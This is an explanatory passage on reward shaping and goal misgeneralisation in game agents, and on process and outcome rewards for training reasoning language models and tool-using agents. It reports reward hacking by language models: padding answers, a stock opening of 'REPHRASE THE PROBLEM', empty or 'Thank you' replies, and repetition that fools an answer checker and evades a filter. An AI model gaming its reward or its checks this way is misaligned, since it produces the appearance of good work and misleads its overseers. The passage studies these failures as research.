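Another game from Langosco and colleagues tests the argument about means and ends more directly. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. It earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys, which are only a means to that end.

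The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent that collected every key would do well. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

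Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because keys are less sparse than chests. They think agents tend to learn substitutes that are easier to recognise or more common than the real goal. If so, an agent trained on a sparse reward may treat a means as an end even when the designer has avoided that mistake by leaving out the shaping reward.

It is hard to say exactly when an agent is pursuing a wrong goal rather than just failing. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of its path, that it is heading for some goal and that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. They tested this on paths they constructed in a 20 × 20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and wandered when it started somewhere else.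 They note that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the network. A layer about halfway through the network outputs 128 grids of numbers, and 11 of these grids track the position of the cheese. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often made the mouse walk to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner.

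They could also make the mouse less likely to go to the cheese by subtracting the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. The mouse then usually headed for the top right. The network seems to contain separate mechanisms for the two destinations, and features of the maze influence which one determines where the mouse goes.

Three distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was near the top right corner, if the path to it from the fork was short, and if the straight-line distance to it from the fork was short. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because the mouse can't walk through walls. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, argues that only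 path length would affect the choice of an agent maximising discounted reward.

But the evidence for this third effect is weak. Leaving straight-line distance out of the prediction lowers its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, greater straight-line distance made the mouse less likely to choose the cheese in nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one. A network might also use straight-line distance as a rough guide to path length, since the two are closely related.

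### Does an agent learn to pursue its reward?

Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, had already argued that it is a mistake to think of reward as the agent's goal. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes reward as something that changes the network during training. When an agent is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the algorithm strengthens the computations that led it to do so. Those computations were about rubbish and bins, so the agent becomes more inclined to put rubbish in bins. It doesn't follow that the agent wants reward or would press a button to get more.

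Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. He replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He points out that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing humans who care mainly about that.

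He also doubts that proofs about optimal policies apply to real agents. Such proofs typically require the agent to try every action in every state, which no agent outside a small simulation can do. He later limited the essay's claims to algorithms such as PPO that adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world.

If Turner is right, a designer choosing between the two rewards should ask which behaviour each will strengthen, as well as which describes the task more accurately. Turner mentions reward shaping as the main exception to the common view that rewards express what the designer wants. In CoinRun, a sparse reward strengthens everything that led to the coin, including running right. A hot-cold reward strengthens each step closer to the coin, even in episodes where the agent never reaches it. In the training levels, most of those steps would also be steps to the right,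 so a hot-cold reward might teach the agent to run right sooner.

His argument also implies that a reward maximized by circling does no harm if the agent never discovers circling. But the agents in the bicycle and boat-racing experiments did discover it, so designers can't ignore which policy maximizes the reward.

Several researchers disagreed with Turner in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. One reply is that an agent that understands its situation well will get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will favour agents that do this. Paul Christiano argued that incomplete exploration would leave an agent pursuing the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden made a similar point about rewards based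 on human feedback, where an agent can nearly always do slightly better by predicting what the human will reward.

Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Early in training, reward and task completion may be so closely correlated that an agent could come to want either or both. Byrnes added that other features of training could favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Chris van Merwijk accepted much of the claim but said that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he co-wrote, already contained it.

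Christiano's condition affects the two rewards differently. If a simulator computes the sparse reward correctly, an agent that pursues reward earns no more than one that pursues the task, with or without potential-based shaping. With a one-sided hot-cold reward, the agent that pursues reward can earn more by circling. If Christiano is right about capable agents, the form of the shaping reward matters more as agents improve. The game-playing agents can't show whether he is right, because none of them is known to understand how its reward works.

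### A direct comparison

The evidence here shows that hot-cold and sparse rewards can each produce the wrong goal, but not which does so more often. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Mini and colleagues report training matched agents on the two rewards and comparing their goals in changed environments, and Marklund and colleagues' results are mathematical.

The maze game would suit such a test. One group of networks would get only a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. A second group would also get a potential-based reward for getting closer along the shortest path, and a third would get the plain hot-cold version. All three would use the same mazes, network design and algorithm. Because the shaped networks might learn faster, the researchers should compare networks with equal training time, and also networks that reach the cheese equally often in mazes like those used in training. They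 would then stop training, move the cheese and count how often each mouse went to the cheese, the corner or somewhere else. Each group would need many separately trained networks, because testing one network on thousands of mazes doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

The size of the training region would affect which goal the agent learns. If the cheese is always in the corner square, the distance to the cheese and the distance to the corner are equal, so the agent can't learn from either reward which one the designer meant. With a 5 × 5 region, the two distances differ near the end of many routes, and the hot-cold reward would penalise a mouse for walking past the cheese toward the corner. Before the mouse reached the cheese, though, the same reward would have encouraged many steps toward the top right. The test would show which effect is stronger.

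## Progress rewards for language models

A language model that solves a maths problem by writing out its reasoning can face the same two delays as the agent in the corridor. It may write dozens of steps, and the usual reward is a sparse *outcome reward*, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. A *process reward* also scores every step, usually with a second neural network called a process reward model.

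The state here is the problem plus the steps written so far, and an action is the next step. Nobody can measure the distance from half a proof to a finished one, so many researchers use the chance of reaching a correct answer instead. To estimate it, they stop a solution after some step and have a model finish it several times. If 12 of 20 attempts reach the correct answer, the estimate is 0.6. A network trained on many such estimates can then score new steps directly. Other process reward models learn from people's judgements of whether each step is correct.

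A step that raises the chance of success is "warmer" and one that lowers it is "colder", but the comparison with distance is flawed in two ways. Cell 5 is five cells from the goal for every agent, whereas the chance of finishing a proof depends on which model is finishing it. More seriously, an agent in the corridor can't change a cell's distance from the goal, but a process score is a network's estimate based on a piece of text, and a model trained to raise that score can learn to write text that the network scores too highly.

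### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define the progress made by a step as

chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

They measure these chances for a separate model, the *prover*, and not for the model in training. Each step then gets credit equal to

outcome + α × progress

where α is a weight that the designer chooses.

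The prover has to be a different model from the one in training because standard algorithms already compare each step's expected outcome with the average for its state. Progress measured on the model in training would repeat that comparison and lead to the same updates as the outcome reward alone. A prover that almost always fails or almost always succeeds is no use either, because its chance of success stays nearly the same whatever the step.

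We can see this with a prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a good step raises p from 0.1 to 0.2:

| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

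A prover of middling ability gives the clearest signal. Setlur and colleagues prove more generally that a prover helps if it separates good steps from bad ones and its ratings of steps don't differ too much from those of the model being trained. The prover can even be weaker than that model. In their training runs, a 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both a 2-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter one.

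This reward resembles potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential, but Setlur and colleagues' training rule gives each step credit only for its own progress. If each step also got credit for all later progress, the intermediate chances would cancel and leave only the outcome reward minus a constant. Under their rule, a good step in a failed solution can still earn positive credit, but the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged no longer applies.

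When the reward was the prover's chance of success itself rather than the change in it, the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", whatever the question. A capable prover is as likely to succeed after a rephrasing as before it, so the step makes no progress but still receives a high score. This is the language-model version of hovering near the goal. In theory the two rewards are equivalent if the algorithm compares every possible step from the same state, since they differ by the same amount for each step. In practice the algorithm samples only a few steps, and the model kept using the safe opening and didn't find anything better.

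Gemma models trained with progress rewards on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, were more than 7% more accurate than those trained with outcome rewards alone. The 2-billion-parameter model also reached the outcome-only accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. That comparison leaves out the training of the scoring network, for which Setlur and colleagues used more than 300,000 partial solutions with about 20 completions each, or some 6 million completions. The main training run for the 2-billion-parameter model used only 320,000 answers. Progress rewards therefore reduce computation for someone who already has the scoring network, but they may not reduce it overall.

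### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Many process reward models score the state after each step. The following problem shows what goes wrong when these scores are added up, which is the obvious way to use them. A club buys 12 tickets at $8 each, gets 25% off and splits the cost among 6 members. How much does each member pay?

1. The full price is 12 × 8 = $96.
2. After the discount it is 0.75 × 96 = $72.
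3. Each member pays 72 / 6 = $12.

Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.5 at the start, then 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 after the three steps. A model can pad this solution by writing "So the full price is $96" after the first step as many times as it likes. The sentence is true and leaves the chance at 0.6. The table adds 1 for a correct final answer:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum of scores, plus outcome | Sum of changes, plus outcome |
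|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Two padding sentences after step 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Step 1, then nine padding sentences and no answer | 0.6 ten times | 6.0 | 0.1 |

If the reward is the sum of the scores, each padding sentence adds 0.6, and the model earns the most by never answering. Rewarding changes in the score removes this incentive, because each padding sentence then adds 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Padding is a form of circling, although the model never returns to exactly the same state because the text keeps getting longer.

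A larger reward for the right answer doesn't solve the problem, because a long enough response can still score higher. If a correct answer is worth 5, the three-step solution earns 7.5, but thirteen sentences at 0.6 each earn 7.8.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used that weight of 5 in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* and saw this failure in training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems with PPO. When they added up the step scores, its answers kept getting longer. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Establish formula", which scored 0.96. Later steps were single words or emojis that scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but those scores were still above zero, and the whole answer earned 146.

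Gao and colleagues had trained the scoring network to label a step correct if any of eight attempts to continue from there reached the right answer. An early step like "Understand pattern" does no harm to those attempts, so it deserves a high score by that standard. The mistake was to add the score to the reward again for every step.

### Capping the scores or taking differences

Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

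reward = min(score − η, 0)

Most steps then receive no reward and bad steps receive a penalty, so padding can't increase the total reward. But no step can receive a positive reward, so a model that can't solve a problem does best to stop early. Only the reward for a correct answer encourages it to continue.

The second remedy, Delta, uses the difference between neighbouring scores:

reward = score of this step − score of the next step

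Each step's process reward is its score minus the next step's score, whereas a hot-cold reward subtracts the previous step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets no process reward because the outcome reward covers it. In the ticket problem the three process rewards are −0.3, 0.9 and 0. Step 1 loses reward because step 2 is better, but the process rewards still add up to 0.6 from step 1 onward and 0.9 from step 2 onward. The return for each step before the last is therefore its own score plus the outcome reward, whatever the later steps score. All three solutions in the table get a process total of 0.6.

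| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Outcome only | 30.6% |
| Outcome + sum of step scores (after one pass through the data) | 11.2% |
| Outcome + Clip | 30.3% |
| Outcome + Delta | 30.7% |
| Outcome + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Other fixes were less reliable. Gao and colleagues tested rewards on artificially padded solutions and found that subtracting a fixed penalty per step or dividing the reward by the number of steps could still give a padded solution a higher reward than the correct one.

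The remedies prevent the collapse, but the process reward then adds little. Across six models, adding the process reward with both Clip and Delta changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with the outcome reward alone. When the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely next word, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

These gains are much smaller than those Setlur and colleagues reported. One reason may be the amount of data per update. They used 32 answers per update, so a sparse reward gave a noisy signal that extra guidance could improve. Gao and colleagues used 8,192 for their small models, and found that larger batches made the outcome reward work better by itself.

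Delta's good results are also surprising because it credits each step for its score rather than for the change in score, and crediting steps for their scores taught Setlur and colleagues' model to rephrase every problem. The weights may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues weighted a correct answer five times as heavily as a step score, while Setlur and colleagues' best settings for progress rewards weighted progress three to five times as heavily as the outcome.

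### Taking the minimum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a solution is only as good as its worst step, so its value should be its lowest step score, not the sum of its step scores. Steps up to and including the worst one get that score as their return. Steps after it get zero, since they didn't cause the mistake.

To do this without rewriting the training algorithm, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights in a solution adding up to 1. When T is small (they used 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on the step with the lowest score, so the sum of the weighted scores is close to the minimum score.

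In the ticket problem, the minimum is 0.6 with or without padding. Using the minimum also avoids another failure that Cheng and colleagues saw with the sum. Their process reward model gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem and low scores to mistakes in the calculation. Training on the sum of these scores made the language model more likely to write opening remarks and less likely to calculate, until it described how to solve problems without solving them.

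They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with several rewards. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, even when they included some outcome rewards. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five sets of maths problems, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training was stable for at least 200 steps:

| Reward (using the minimum) | Average on five test sets | Average without AMC23 |
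|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Process only | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Process, plus outcome on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

On one of the tests, the runs with process rewards matched the outcome-only run in about 30% as many steps. The mixed reward's advantage in final accuracy is less certain, because most of it comes from one test, AMC23, where the mixed run scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. The evidence is better for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model. On that model, the mixed reward beat the outcome reward by 3.8 points on average and did better on four of the five tests.

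Using the minimum did not stop the model from exploiting the scoring network. In the process-only run, the process reward rose sharply from training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The network scores each step of an answer without information about whether more steps will follow, and "Thank you" contains no error as the opening of an answer.

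In a different version of the training rule, the model learned to write its whole solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines that the scorer used to separate steps. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to how that version compared answers with one another, which penalised those with more steps. But using the minimum step score also favours short answers, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Using the sum favours long answers when scores are positive. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that other studies have found both extremely short and extremely long answers, with no improvement in accuracy.

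A scorer that a model can learn to fool during training can still help choose among finished answers. In one test, a model wrote 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, and Cheng and colleagues' process reward model picked one. Its choices were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer. The model that wrote the answers had never trained against the scorer, so it had not learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

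### Why DeepSeek chose outcome rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained one of the best-known reasoning models without process rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward had two equally weighted parts. One part rewarded correct answers, which a program checked by comparing them with the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. The other rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

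DeepSeek's researchers rejected neural reward models for these tasks, whether they scored steps or final answers. They had observed that language models learn to exploit reward models in large-scale training, and retraining the reward models in response takes computing power and complicates the process. They also suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would keep the language model from finding better methods. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's history, adds two reasons from DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts with process rewards. Defining a single step in general reasoning is hard, and so is judging whether an intermediate step is correct.

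R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The starting figure helps explain why a sparse reward was enough. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm, GRPO, gave each one the credit

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Leaving aside the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that already solves about one problem in six will often produce a group with both correct and wrong answers. The robot arm that hit its target once in 2 million steps had almost no successes to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, states more generally that results depend heavily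 on how often the original model already finds high-reward answers.

DeepSeek used other rewards for the final model, R1. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. They also used neural reward models to make general answers more helpful and harmless, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

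R1-Zero shows that outcome rewards can work very well on problems with checkable answers, but not that a better-designed process reward would have failed. Cheng and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Their process-only model eventually exploited its scorer, but adding a few outcome rewards delayed or prevented this, and training was still faster.

### Outcome rewards can fail too

An outcome check evaluates only the result. A test suite accepts any program that passes its tests, even if it would fail on other inputs, and an answer checker accepts a correct number regardless of how the model reached it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists correct answers reached through wrong reasoning among the common forms of reward hacking.

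Cheng and colleagues found that an answer checker contributed to the collapse of a training run that combined outcome rewards with process rewards at double strength. At step 361, the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and by step 365 accuracy had fallen sharply. The researchers tried withholding rewards from answers in which a program detected repeated text, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the program missed.

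This run used both rewards, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the outcome reward alone. But it shows that a rule-based check is not automatically safe. The checker scored the final answers correctly but could not penalise the pages of repetition around them.

### Agents that use tools

Language models also carry out tasks as agents over many turns, such as searching the web, editing files or changing a customer's booking. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the longer the task, the harder it is to tell from a single reward at the end which turns mattered. Several groups have therefore built progress rewards for individual turns.

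*ProCredit* (2026) comes closest to the hot-cold reward in the corridor. Many agent tasks come with a list of automatic checks on the finished work. *ProCredit* runs these checks after every turn, and the turn's reward is the change in the fraction passed. If an agent goes from passing two of five checks to three, it earns 0.2, and if it undoes that work, it loses 0.2. Two failed attempts with the same outcome reward can then get different credit. No network estimates the progress, so the agent can't exploit a network's errors, but it can still exploit gaps in the checks.

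In these experiments, rewarding only the fraction passed at the end didn't help. The agents benefited from getting credit on the turn when they made progress. Discounting later rewards made them stop sooner and fail more of the hard tasks. It may have discouraged them from tasks that require breaking something before fixing it, just as it kept the agent behind the wall from taking the detour.

For tasks without such checks, *DeltaTTG* (2026) trains a network to predict how much text the agent still has to write before it succeeds. Turns that reduce this estimate get more of the credit for the outcome. Training data are easy to get because any recorded success shows how much text remained at each point. But rambling attempts can inflate the estimate, as they do other distances learned from experience.

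Per-turn rewards can also make agents worse. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents on customer service tasks with a simulated customer. Simple per-turn rewards lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points, because the credit they assigned didn't match which turns distinguished good attempts from bad ones. To remedy this, the team analysed recorded attempts to find which behaviours separated success from failure, and set the rewards accordingly.

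*CM2* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to open-ended tasks that no program can check. It breaks the desired behaviour in each turn into yes-or-no questions that a language model can answer by pointing to evidence. Although the judging is detailed, CM2 still gives rewards sparsely to keep training stable.
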